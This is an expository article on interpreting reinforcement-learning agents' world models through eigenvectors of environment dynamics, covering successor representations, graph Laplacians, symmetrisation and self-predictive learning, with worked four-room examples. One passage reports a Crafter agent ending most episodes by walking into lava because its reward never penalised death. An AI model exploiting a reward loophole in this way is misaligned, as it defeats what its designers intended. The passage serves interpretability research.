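# Interpreting the world models of reinforcement-learning agents through the eigenvectors of their environment's dynamics

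## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program's designers assign to outcomes. In most current systems the agent is a neural network. It turns each observation into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and uses them to pick an action. The designers choose the reward, the training environment and the learning rule, but training determines what the activations represent. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent would like to know what the activations encode about the environment, the agent's goal, and whether it looks ahead before it acts.

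One proposal for interpreting agents' world models uses eigenvectors, a tool from linear algebra. In any environment, some situations lead easily to others and some hardly ever do, and eigenvectors summarise this pattern of movement. If training makes a network compress its observations in a way that follows the pattern, the main directions along which its activations vary should match the eigenvectors, which a researcher can calculate from the environment without examining the network. Neuroscientists have argued something similar about place cells and grid cells, neurons that fire according to where an animal is.

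### Agents, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with a fixed probability p(s′ | s, a). One of the chapter's examples is a can-collecting robot with two states, battery high and battery low. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Searching may drain the battery completely, which gives a reward of −3. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

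A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. To compare policies, we need a single number that summarizes all future rewards. The standard choice is the discounted return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward is multiplied by about 0.39. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. It satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

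A state's value therefore depends on both the rewards and the dynamics. In the chapter's gridworld, a walker moves at random on a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 and moves the walker to a place from which it will probably hit the edge. With γ = 0.9, the value of that square is 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10.

Designers choose a reward to express what they want, but the trained agent may do something else. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. In each episode, the agent earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 points for changes in health. In 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes, it ended the episode by walking into lava.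 Doing so didn't reduce its reward, whereas a slow decline from hunger or thirst would have reduced it a little at every step. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 points for dying, the habit disappeared. They could explain this habit from the reward scheme and the agent's behaviour, but interpretability researchers hope to detect such problems in the network before they show up in behaviour.

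Few agents see the whole state. A robot's camera image, for example, doesn't show what is behind a closed door, although that is part of the state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy over histories. A history h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and the agent's internal summary of it is written z = φ(h). This z is the latent representation, the vector of internal activations that a trained network assigns to an observation or history. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early and influential system by Ha and Schmidhuber that compressed images of 64 by 64 pixels into vectors of 32 numbers.

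### World models, explicit and implicit

A world model is internal structure that lets an agent predict what follows from its situation and its actions, whether engineers trained it for that purpose or it formed as a by-product. Definitions vary, and some disputes about whether a network "has" a world model are about what the term means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that the network represent the current state of the world in some non-trivial way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model more strictly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Eigenvectors fall somewhere between these definitions, because each is a pattern over states, like a map, but is derived from the transitions between them.

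An explicit world model is a component built to make predictions. The standard example is the Dreamer family of agents, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains. An encoder turns the observation into a compact latent vector. A recurrent network combines that vector and the latest action into a running summary of the past, and a dynamics model uses the summary to predict the next latent vector. The model can then run on its own predictions, without further observations, to produce imagined futures in which the agent practises its policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned in this way to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. MuZero also has an explicit model, but it does not reconstruct its observations.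 It uses its latent states to predict only reward, value and promising actions, and a search procedure then explores these states move by move.

Many agents, called model-free, have no such component. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) attributes their far greater popularity to simplicity and scalability. Any knowledge a model-free agent has of its environment is implicit in the weights of its policy and value networks, and Zidan and colleagues point out that it can be harder to interpret there. A researcher using Dreamer can at least decode an imagined future and look at it.

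The Crafter agent is model-free, and Naderi and her colleagues looked for an implicit model in its critic, the network that estimates value. They froze the critic and edited its inputs one item at a time. In Crafter, a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe in hand. A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward should raise its estimate whenever a diamond appears, with or without the pickaxe. They compared four versions of each state, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic's estimate was highest for the version with both in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for random ranking. So the critic seems to have learned a rule of the game that nobody trained it to predict. But the test measures only the critic's output, and many different arrangements of the activations could produce the same output.

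Richens and colleagues have a more general argument that implicit models are unavoidable. They consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n sub-goals, and that succeeds at each with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Give such an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and its first move betrays which of them is likelier to succeed. From enough of these choices an algorithm can reconstruct every transition probability P to within

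√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a fifty-fifty transition and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 100. An agent that can plan only for its next step reveals nothing about the dynamics. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, but the reconstruction is less accurate for agents that randomise. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) instead recovers the dynamics from an agent's estimates of each action's value for each of many goals.

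These theorems show that the model can be recovered from the agent's choices or value estimates across many goals. They don't apply to an agent with one fixed task, and they don't describe how the agent's activations are organized. The eigenvector proposal is a guess about that organization.

### A chain of four states

Once the policy is fixed, a Markov decision process reduces to a table of probabilities, the transition matrix P. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, averaged over the actions the policy might take: P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s.

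Take four states in a row, like the rooms of a short corridor, and a walker that steps left or right with probability ½ each. If a step would carry it off the end, it stays put. The matrix is:

| from \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

A pattern assigns a number to each room. Multiplying it by P replaces each room's number with the average of the numbers a walker starting there may find one step later. This changes the shape of most patterns. An eigenvector is a pattern v that P only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue, so Pv = λv. The corridor has four eigenvectors.

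| eigenvalue | room 1 | room 2 | room 3 | room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.707 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 |
| 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.707 | 0.38 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.38 |

The second row is easy to check by hand. From room 1, the walker's next room has a value of 0.92 or 0.38 with equal chance. The average is 0.65, which is 0.707 times 0.92. From room 2, the next value is 0.92 or −0.38, and the average is 0.27, which is 0.707 times 0.38. The other two rooms give the same results with the signs reversed.

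The constant pattern is an eigenvector because averaging equal numbers gives the same number back, but it can't distinguish the rooms because it has the same entry for each one. The second eigenvector can, because its entries fall steadily from one end of the corridor to the other. Someone given only the matrix of transition probabilities, with the rooms relabelled at random, could compute this eigenvector and sort the rooms by their entries to recover the layout of the corridor. They might get its mirror image, since multiplying an eigenvector by −1 leaves it an eigenvector.

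An eigenvalue measures how long its pattern stays useful for prediction. After k steps, the expected entry is λᵏ times the starting entry. For the end-to-end pattern, the expected entry halves every two steps, so after ten steps it is 1/32 of its starting value. The pattern that contrasts the ends with the middle has eigenvalue 0, so its expected entry is 0 after one step. *Fastest Mixing Markov Chain on a Path* (Boyd, Diaconis and colleagues, 2006) studies walks of this kind on a line of any length. The largest eigenvalue magnitude after the leading 1 determines how quickly the starting position stops being useful for predicting where such a walk will be.

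Patterns that change slowly along the transitions, and so have the largest eigenvalues of P, are called low-frequency eigenvectors. In larger environments they describe the large-scale layout, as *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) explains. The corridor's four patterns are also the eigenvectors of the successor representation, which tabulates expected future visits to each state, and of the graph Laplacian, which records which states are linked. Both objects recur throughout the literature.

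The transition matrix P depends on the policy as well as the environment. A walker that always goes right in the same four rooms has a different P, and the end-to-end pattern above is not an eigenvector of it. Comparing a network with eigenvectors therefore requires choosing a reference policy, whose transition matrix supplies them. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues choose this policy in advance, for instance a uniform random walk, and keep it fixed while the agent's own behaviour changes.

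Reward, however, does not appear in the matrix P. If the random walker receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in room 4, and γ = 0.9, the values of the four rooms are 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. Moving the reward to room 1 reverses the order of these values but does not change P or its eigenvectors.

### The argument in four premises

To get from a corridor to a claim about a trained agent, the argument needs four premises:

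1. The dynamics of the environment have informative eigenvectors.
2. Training pushes an agent's latent representation towards those eigenvectors.
3. A researcher can measure the agreement, and can tell it apart from chance and from mere smoothness.
4. Agreement reveals something about the agent's goals and its planning.

The eigenvectors of an environment's dynamics are useful for more than sorting four rooms. Researchers already use them to build agents. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) lists four uses: exploring, transferring knowledge between tasks, shaping rewards, and discovering options, which are multi-step actions that an agent can reuse. In each case, an engineer computes the eigenvectors or designs an algorithm to learn something equivalent.

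The premise about training concerns networks that were not explicitly trained to represent eigenvectors. The Crafter agent's objective has terms for reward and value but none for eigenvectors, so training can only encourage the agent to represent them indirectly. This effect may well differ between an agent like Dreamer, which has to predict its next latent state, and one that uses its latent states only to estimate value.

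A network's activations can correlate with an eigenvector even if the network has learned nothing about movement. In the corridor, adjacent rooms tend to look alike, so if a network only copied its camera image, its activations would drift gradually from one end to the other and correlate with the end-to-end eigenvector. To guard against this, Li and colleagues include a condition in their definition. They don't count a supposed world model as learned if a simple function, such as a linear one, can already compute it from the raw input.

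The last premise matters most to anyone worried about what an agent will do. It has to connect the agent's map of its environment to its goal, and a study of a network outside reinforcement learning shows that the two can be separate. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a language-model-style network trained to predict a taxi's turns on random drives through Manhattan. They could decode 99.6% of the city's intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy, so it had a faithful map. A separate circular pattern of activations, a "goal compass", encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but could seldom reach distant destinations.

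An agent can have a map of its environment without searching it to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a model-free agent that pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's internal states represent sequences of future moves and their consequences, and the researchers believe it learned, without being given a search procedure, to search an implicit model of its puzzle. The fourth premise is that the eigenvectors help distinguish such an agent from one that has the same map but only reacts.

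## When the successor representation and the graph Laplacian share eigenvectors

The transition matrix P, the successor representation and the graph Laplacian share their eigenvectors in the four-room corridor, where the walker moves at random and can undo any step. Trained agents, however, head for goals and sometimes can't undo a step. For these agents, the successor representation still has the eigenvectors of P, but the graph Laplacian may not, and in some environments P has too few eigenvectors to be much use.

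### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that an agent should represent two states similarly if similar states follow them. Straight-line distance is a poor guide to whether two states meet this condition. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, give the example of a nearby point behind a wall, which takes an agent longer to reach than a more distant point with no wall in the way.

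To make the idea exact, start a walker in state s and count its visits to state s′, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. The start itself counts as a visit. The expected total is the entry M(s, s′) of the successor representation, or SR. The probability of being in s′ after t steps is an entry of Pᵗ, the matrix P multiplied by itself t times, so

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum converges because γ is less than 1. Multiplying the sum by γP gives the same sum without its first term, so γPM = M − I. This rearranges to (I − γP)M = I, so M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

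For the random walker in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the SR is:

| from \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3.97 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| **2** | 2.63 | 3.21 | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| **3** | 1.87 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| **4** | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3.97 |

Each row sums to 10, because an endless walk has a discounted length of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps. The last column lists the values from the earlier example, in which room 4 gave a reward of 1. In general, v = Mr, where r lists the expected reward in each state. If the reward moves, an agent that has M can find the new values of its current policy with one multiplication.

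M has an entry for every pair of states, which makes it unworkable for an agent that sees camera images. Successor features avoid this problem by tracking features of states instead of visits to each state. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, define them as the expected discounted sums of any chosen features φ of the states the agent passes through. If the columns of a matrix Φ hold the features, the successor features are MΦ. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the successor features are the same as the SR.

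An agent usually has to learn its successor features, because they depend on future states as well as the present one. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues identify the exception, which occurs when one step of the dynamics turns each feature into a combination of the same features. The features then span an invariant subspace, and the successor features are fixed combinations of the features at the present state. In the corridor, the constant pattern and the end-to-end pattern form such a set. One step turns a·(constant) + b·(end-to-end) into a·(constant) + 0.707b·(end-to-end), and the discounted sum over all steps is 10a·(constant) + 2.75b·(end-to-end). The features don't have to be eigenvectors. Any two mixtures of these patterns would also work, provided neither is a multiple of the other.

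### From links to Laplacians

The graph Laplacian is built from less detailed information than P, namely which states are directly linked. In the corridor, each room is linked to its neighbours, and each end room is also linked to itself because a walker that bumps into the wall stays put. Several matrices can be built from these links.

| matrix | definition | row for room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| adjacency W | 1 for a link, 0 for none | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
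| degree D | row sums of W, on the diagonal | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| random walk | D⁻¹W | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| combinatorial Laplacian | D − W | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| normalised Laplacian | D^(−1/2)(D − W)D^(−1/2) | ½, −½, 0, 0 |

The random-walk matrix D⁻¹W equals the corridor's P. In other environments, making the two match can require choosing the self-link weights carefully. On a grid with four moves, two of the moves from a corner hit a wall and leave the walker in place, so W needs a self-link of weight 2 there. With a weight of 1, D⁻¹W would not describe a walker that picks its moves uniformly.

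Multiplying a pattern by D − W gives, for each state, the sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector's eigenvalue equals the sum of its squared differences across all links, divided by the sum of its squared entries, so it measures how rough the pattern is. The eigenvalue is 0.59 for the end-to-end pattern and 3.41 for the pattern whose sign alternates from room to room. A low-frequency pattern is therefore one with a small eigenvalue, a definition that doesn't depend on how the rooms look or where they are on a map.

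Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, called the eigenvectors of the Laplacian proto-value functions because he wanted to build value functions out of them. In a gridworld with three rooms and 1,260 states, he reproduced the rough shape of the optimal value function with 10 of them and matched it fairly accurately with 20. Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, used a smaller world of two rooms joined by a door. In that world, the second-smoothest eigenvector is negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, so its sign alone shows which room the agent is in.

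They could have used the eigenvectors of P, but they list three reasons not to. P may have complex eigenvalues, the agent doesn't know P and may need many samples to estimate it, and P changes whenever the policy does. A list of links is easier to obtain, and its Laplacian is symmetric, which guarantees real, orthogonal eigenvectors.

### Why the eigenvectors agree

That M has the eigenvectors of P takes three lines to prove. Suppose Pv = λv. Then:

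- (I − γP)v = (1 − γλ)v.
- Multiplying both sides by M gives v = (1 − γλ)Mv.
- Dividing by 1 − γλ gives Mv = v / (1 − γλ).

The divisor is never zero because no eigenvalue of P is larger than 1 in size and γ is less than 1. Reversing the steps shows that M has no other eigenvectors. The proof works for any policy and any finite environment, so the SR and the transition matrix always share eigenvectors in this setting.

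The link to the Laplacian also requires that P = D⁻¹W for some symmetric W. The normalised Laplacian is then D^(1/2)(I − P)D^(−1/2). If Pv = λv, multiplying D^(1/2)v by this matrix gives D^(1/2)(I − P)v = (1 − λ)D^(1/2)v, so D^(1/2)v is an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian with eigenvalue 1 − λ.

In 2017 Machado and colleagues stated this as a theorem about the SR of a uniform random policy, and credited the observation to Stachenfeld and colleagues. If λ_SR is an eigenvalue of the SR with eigenvector e_SR, the normalised Laplacian has the eigenvalue and eigenvector

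λ_PVF = 1 − (1 − 1/λ_SR)/γ,  e_PVF = γ⁻¹ D^(1/2) e_SR.

In the later paper, Machado and colleagues require a uniform random policy, a deterministic and symmetric environment (the agent can reverse every transition), and the same number of actions in every state. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) assumes a uniform random policy and a symmetric transition matrix.

The corridor meets all these conditions. With γ = 0.9, its eigenvalues are:

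| pattern | P | SR | I − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| end to end | 0.707 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| ends against middle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| alternating | −0.707 | 0.61 | 1.71 |

The smoothest eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues in the successor representation but the smallest in the graph Laplacian. This matters in practice because, as Machado and colleagues noted in 2017, a noisy estimate of a matrix tends to preserve its largest eigenvalues better than its smallest.

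The factor γ⁻¹ in the theorem doesn't matter, since any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector. The factor D^(1/2) matters unless every state has the same degree. In the corridor every degree is 2, so D^(1/2) multiplies every entry by the same number. If a walker in an end room always steps inwards instead of sometimes bumping into the wall, the end rooms have degree 1 and the middle rooms degree 2. The end-to-end eigenvector of P and of the SR is then 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, while that of the normalised Laplacian is 1, 0.71, −0.71, −1. The constant eigenvector of P and of the SR becomes 1, 1.41, 1.41, 1 for the normalised Laplacian. These changes are small, but a researcher who compares activations with the normalised Laplacian's eigenvectors should first divide those eigenvectors by D^(1/2), or some of the mismatch will come from the choice of matrix.

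The theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. If every move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the walker where it was, the environment is no longer deterministic, but the new transition matrix is 0.1I + 0.9P, which has the same eigenvectors as P. More generally, the argument requires only a reversible walk. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2024) defines reversibility through the stationary distribution π, the share of time the walker spends in each state in the long run. A walk is reversible if it moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. The matrix of these frequencies is then symmetric and can serve as W, with the entries of π as the degrees.

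A walk can be strongly biased in one direction and still be reversible. If the corridor walker steps right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3, in the long run it still passes through each doorway equally often in both directions, because it can't go right through a doorway again without first coming back. The walk is therefore reversible, and its eigenvectors are real. The second eigenvector is 1, 0.50, 0.03, −0.18. It still puts the rooms in order, but the agent's preference for going right makes their spacing different from the uniform walk's.

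### What the discount factor changes

The discount factor γ does not appear in P, so it can't affect the eigenvectors of M. It only changes how much each one contributes. For the corridor, the eigenvalues of the SR are:

| γ | constant | end to end | ends against middle | alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.55 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.75 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.59 |

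With γ = 0, the SR is the identity matrix and weights all patterns equally. As γ grows, it gives more weight to smooth patterns. Most of the growth is in the eigenvalue of the constant pattern, which is uninformative, while the other eigenvalues level off.

The alternating pattern shows how the SR differs from a forecast for a single time step. Its eigenvalue, −0.707, has the same magnitude as the end-to-end pattern's, so both have faded equally after ten steps. But the alternating pattern's expected entry changes sign at every step, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel in the SR's discounted sum, and the pattern has the smallest eigenvalue in M.

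The same weights explain why a few smooth patterns can approximate a value function. Mahadevan and Maggioni write the reward as a sum of eigenvectors, and the value function is then the same sum with each term multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). With a reward of 1 in room 4 and γ = 0.9, the constant and end-to-end patterns alone give values of 1.33, 2.01, 2.99 and 3.67, against true values of 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. The approximation isn't guaranteed to be good, because a reward can be orthogonal to all the smooth patterns. For example, with a reward of 1 in the end rooms and −1 in the middle rooms, those two patterns would give a value of 0 in every room.

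### One-way moves

Now suppose the corridor walker always steps right, and stays in room 4 when it gets there. Starting from room 1, its discounted visits to the four rooms are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29. Every room has a different row in M, so the SR still distinguishes all four. But P and M are now defective, meaning they have fewer linearly independent eigenvectors than rows. They have only two, one that is constant and one that is 1 in room 1 and 0 everywhere else. These are enough to pick out room 1, but not to put the other three in order.

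Adding a one-way door from room 4 to room 1 makes the walker circle the rooms forever. P again has four eigenvectors, but two of them are complex. One has entries 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1, and its eigenvalue is also i. Each step multiplies the pattern by i, which is a quarter turn in the complex plane. The pattern never fades because the eigenvalue has size 1, which fits the fact that anyone who knows where the walker started can predict its position at every later step. But a researcher can't plot the pattern as an ordinary heat map of the rooms, or say whether i ranks above −i. In the SR with γ = 0.9, the two complex eigenvalues become 0.55 ± 0.50i, which are no easier to rank.

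Seabrook and Wiskott say that walks are normally non-reversible outside simple gridworlds and nearly uniform policies. Much of the literature on SR eigenvectors assumes reversibility, sometimes without saying so, because plotting the eigenvectors as maps requires them to be real. Seabrook and Wiskott know of one study that does not assume reversibility, and it plots only the real parts of the eigenvectors.

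Whether the Laplacian "fails" here depends partly on the definition. *Learning Representation and Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Mahadevan, 2009) defines a Laplacian as any matrix whose rows sum to zero and whose off-diagonal entries are never positive. Under this definition, I − P is a Laplacian for every walk and always has the same eigenvectors as the SR. But those eigenvectors can still be complex or too few to form a basis, so the broader definition preserves the equivalence without making it more useful.

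### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

Singular vectors are another way to break a matrix into patterns, and every matrix has a full set of them. For the SR, each pair of singular vectors consists of a pattern v over the states the walker visits and a pattern u over the states it starts from, with Mv = σu for some number σ ≥ 0. The u patterns are real and orthogonal to one another, and so are the v patterns. For the random walker in the corridor, M is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so u and v are the same eigenvector of M.

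For the walker that always steps right, the singular vectors differ from the eigenvectors and recover the order of the rooms, which the eigenvectors lose. With γ = 0.9, the starting-state pattern with the second-largest σ is 0.96, 0.49, −0.27, −0.87, which is close to the random walker's end-to-end pattern of 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92.

When the walk is not reversible, however, the singular vectors of M generally depend on γ, and a step of the dynamics does not simply rescale them, so they lack the property that made eigenvectors useful for prediction. In 2017 Machado and colleagues suggested using the right eigenvectors of the SR when it is not symmetric, but in a later paper they described its singular vectors as a generalisation of proto-value functions. The choice matters for interpretability because principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of a network's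 activations, computes singular vectors. If an environment has many one-way moves, the principal components could differ from the eigenvectors even when the agent's activations are exact copies of the rows of M.

### What symmetrisation repairs and discards

The usual remedy for complex eigenvectors is symmetrisation, which replaces the walk by one that treats forward and backward moves alike. Mahadevan and Maggioni do this in the simplest way, by linking two states if the agent can get from either one to the other in a single step. A more careful method takes account of how often the walker makes each move. Let Π be the diagonal matrix of long-run shares π. Then Π⁻¹PᵀΠ is the transition matrix of the walk in reverse, as in a film played backwards, and the symmetrised matrix is

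P̄ = ½(P + Π⁻¹PᵀΠ).

P̄ describes a walker that, at each step, follows the original dynamics forwards or backwards with equal probability. Seabrook and Wiskott show that P̄ always has a full set of real eigenvectors, which are orthogonal under a weighting of the states by π. A researcher can plot these eigenvectors and rank them by eigenvalue.

P̄ loses the direction of travel. In the one-way loop, the symmetrised walker goes clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, and a loop running the other way would have the same P̄. The eigenvalues i and −i both become 0, so patterns that contrast opposite rooms are useless for predicting the symmetrised walker after one step, although the real walker is perfectly predictable. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues symmetrise their reference policy in this way, and note that the resulting successor features are exact for the symmetrised walk but only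 approximate for the policy itself.

The order of operations also matters. One can symmetrise P and then compute its SR, or compute the SR first and average it with the SR of the reversed walk, which counts past visits instead of future ones. The results are the same for a reversible walk but generally differ otherwise, because symmetrising and taking several steps don't commute. After two steps, the walker in the loop is always in the opposite room, but the symmetrised walker is equally likely to be there or back where it started. Seabrook and Wiskott note that symmetrising the SR directly typically leaves no set of eigenvectors common to all time scales. The eigenvectors can then depend on γ, as singular vectors do.

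Weighting by π fails for the walker that always steps right. That walker ends up in room 4 for good, so the long-run shares of the other rooms are zero and Π has no inverse. The cruder method still works and gives the same D − W as for the random walker. This restores the order of the rooms, but only by treating a one-way corridor as two-way. Losing the direction is serious for someone worried about what an agent might do. If a graph of Crafter included death as a state, symmetrisation would link the lava and the ground beside it in both directions.

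### Continuous states and slow features

When states are continuous, like the angle and speed of a pendulum, the finite table P is replaced by an operator that takes any function f of the state and returns the expected value of f one step later. This is called the transition operator or, especially when the dynamics are deterministic, the Koopman operator. Its eigenfunctions take the place of eigenvectors, and the discounted sum over future steps again turns an eigenvalue λ into 1/(1 − γλ). The continuous version of the Laplacian is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, whose eigenfunctions on a circle are sines and cosines, as Mahadevan explained in 2005. Slow feature analysis finds similar functions from data alone. Given a stream of observations, it looks for functions that change as little as possible from one moment to the next, while requiring each to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated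 with the others. The average squared change of such a function is 2(1 − c), where c is the correlation between its successive values. For the end-to-end pattern in the corridor, c is 0.707, the same as its eigenvalue. Seabrook and Wiskott prove that if each observation identifies the current state, then with unlimited data the slow features are the eigenvectors of P̄, apart from the constant one. The squared change is the same whether the data run forwards or backwards, so slow feature analysis automatically symmetrises the dynamics.

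## Why training might push latent states towards these eigenvectors

Engineers can write an objective whose solution is the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian. Most agents instead train by predicting their next latent state, estimating values, reconstructing images, or collecting reward. The second premise is that such training still pushes latent states towards the eigenvectors. Researchers have proved a version of this for only some of these objectives, and in simplified settings.

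The theorems mostly concern a network with fewer features than the environment has states. Such a network can't represent every pattern, and the training objective determines which ones it represents. Nearly all the proofs identify only the span of the represented eigenvectors, meaning the set of all their linear combinations. In the corridor, a network with two features might represent the constant pattern and the end-to-end pattern, or their sum and their difference. A linear layer on top can compute the same functions from either pair, but someone who plots one unit at a time would find the end-to-end eigenvector only in the first network.

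### Self-predictive learning

In self-predictive learning, a network learns features from which it can predict its own features one step later. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the simplest version. Each state s has a row of k features φ(s), the rows form a matrix Φ, and a small k-by-k matrix F makes the prediction. The loss is the average of

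‖φ(s)F − φ(s′)‖²

over transitions from s to s′ under a fixed policy. This loss has an obvious flaw, because a network that gives every state the same features predicts them perfectly and has learned nothing.

Practical systems avoid this collapse with two design choices. The predictor F learns faster than the features, and a "stop-gradient" treats the target φ(s′) as a fixed number, so training can't reduce the loss by moving the target. Tang and colleagues idealise both. They assume that F is always the best predictor for the current features, that learning proceeds in infinitely small steps, that all starting states are equally likely, and that the columns of Φ start out orthonormal (ΦᵀΦ = I). The learning rule then simplifies in three steps:

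- The least-squares predictor is F = ΦᵀPΦ.
- With the target fixed, gradient descent moves Φ in the direction (PΦ − ΦF)Fᵀ, apart from a constant factor.
- Substituting F gives dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ)PΦFᵀ.

The factor I − ΦΦᵀ removes whatever the current features can already express, so every change is at right angles to all of them. Multiplying the last equation by Φᵀ confirms this, since Φᵀ(I − ΦΦᵀ) = Φᵀ − Φᵀ = 0. ΦᵀΦ therefore never changes, so the features can rotate but can't shrink to zero or merge into one. In simulations on random environments, the features began to merge when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

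Learning stops if the features span an invariant subspace of P, because I − ΦΦᵀ then maps PΦ to zero. Let f be the sum of the squared entries of F. Tang and colleagues prove that if P is symmetric, f never decreases during training, and that it is largest when the features span the k eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. The maximum equals the sum of the squares of those eigenvalues. This resembles principal component analysis with the transition matrix in place of a table of data.

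Self-prediction ranks eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, so in the corridor it ranks the end-to-end pattern (0.707) and the alternating pattern (−0.707) equally. A network with two features could therefore learn the constant pattern and the alternating one, which gives almost no information about where in the corridor the agent is. Predicting several steps ahead, as practical systems do, replaces P by Pⁿ and does not break the tie. A walker that stays put half the time would break it, because the four eigenvalues become 1, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.15.

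The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the maximum. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states and one feature, in which the walker changes state with probability 0.9. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 1, and the contrast between the states has eigenvalue −0.8. A feature that starts near the contrast settles there, because to reach the constant pattern it would have to pass through a point where F = 0 and learning stops. Tang and colleagues describe the feature as ending at such a point, but that seems to be a mistake, since f is 0 there and their theorem says f can't fall from its starting value of nearly 0.64.

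When P is not symmetric, f can fall. In 100 random environments, f still usually rose substantially, though not always to its maximum. In a three-state environment built to have very different left and right singular vectors, f barely changed. Tang and colleagues address this by learning two sets of features, one for predicting forwards and one for predicting backwards, which leads to singular vectors instead of eigenvectors.

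### What changes when the prediction depends on the action

In practice, self-predictive agents also give the predictor the action taken. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each action a its own predictor and its own transition matrix Tₐ. They assumed a uniform random policy, symmetric matrices Tₐ, and eigenvectors common to all actions. Under these assumptions, the best features span the top eigenvectors of the average of Tₐ². Each eigenvector is therefore ranked by the average of its squared eigenvalues across actions. A predictor without actions ranks it by the square of its average eigenvalue, which is smaller by the variance of the eigenvalue across actions.

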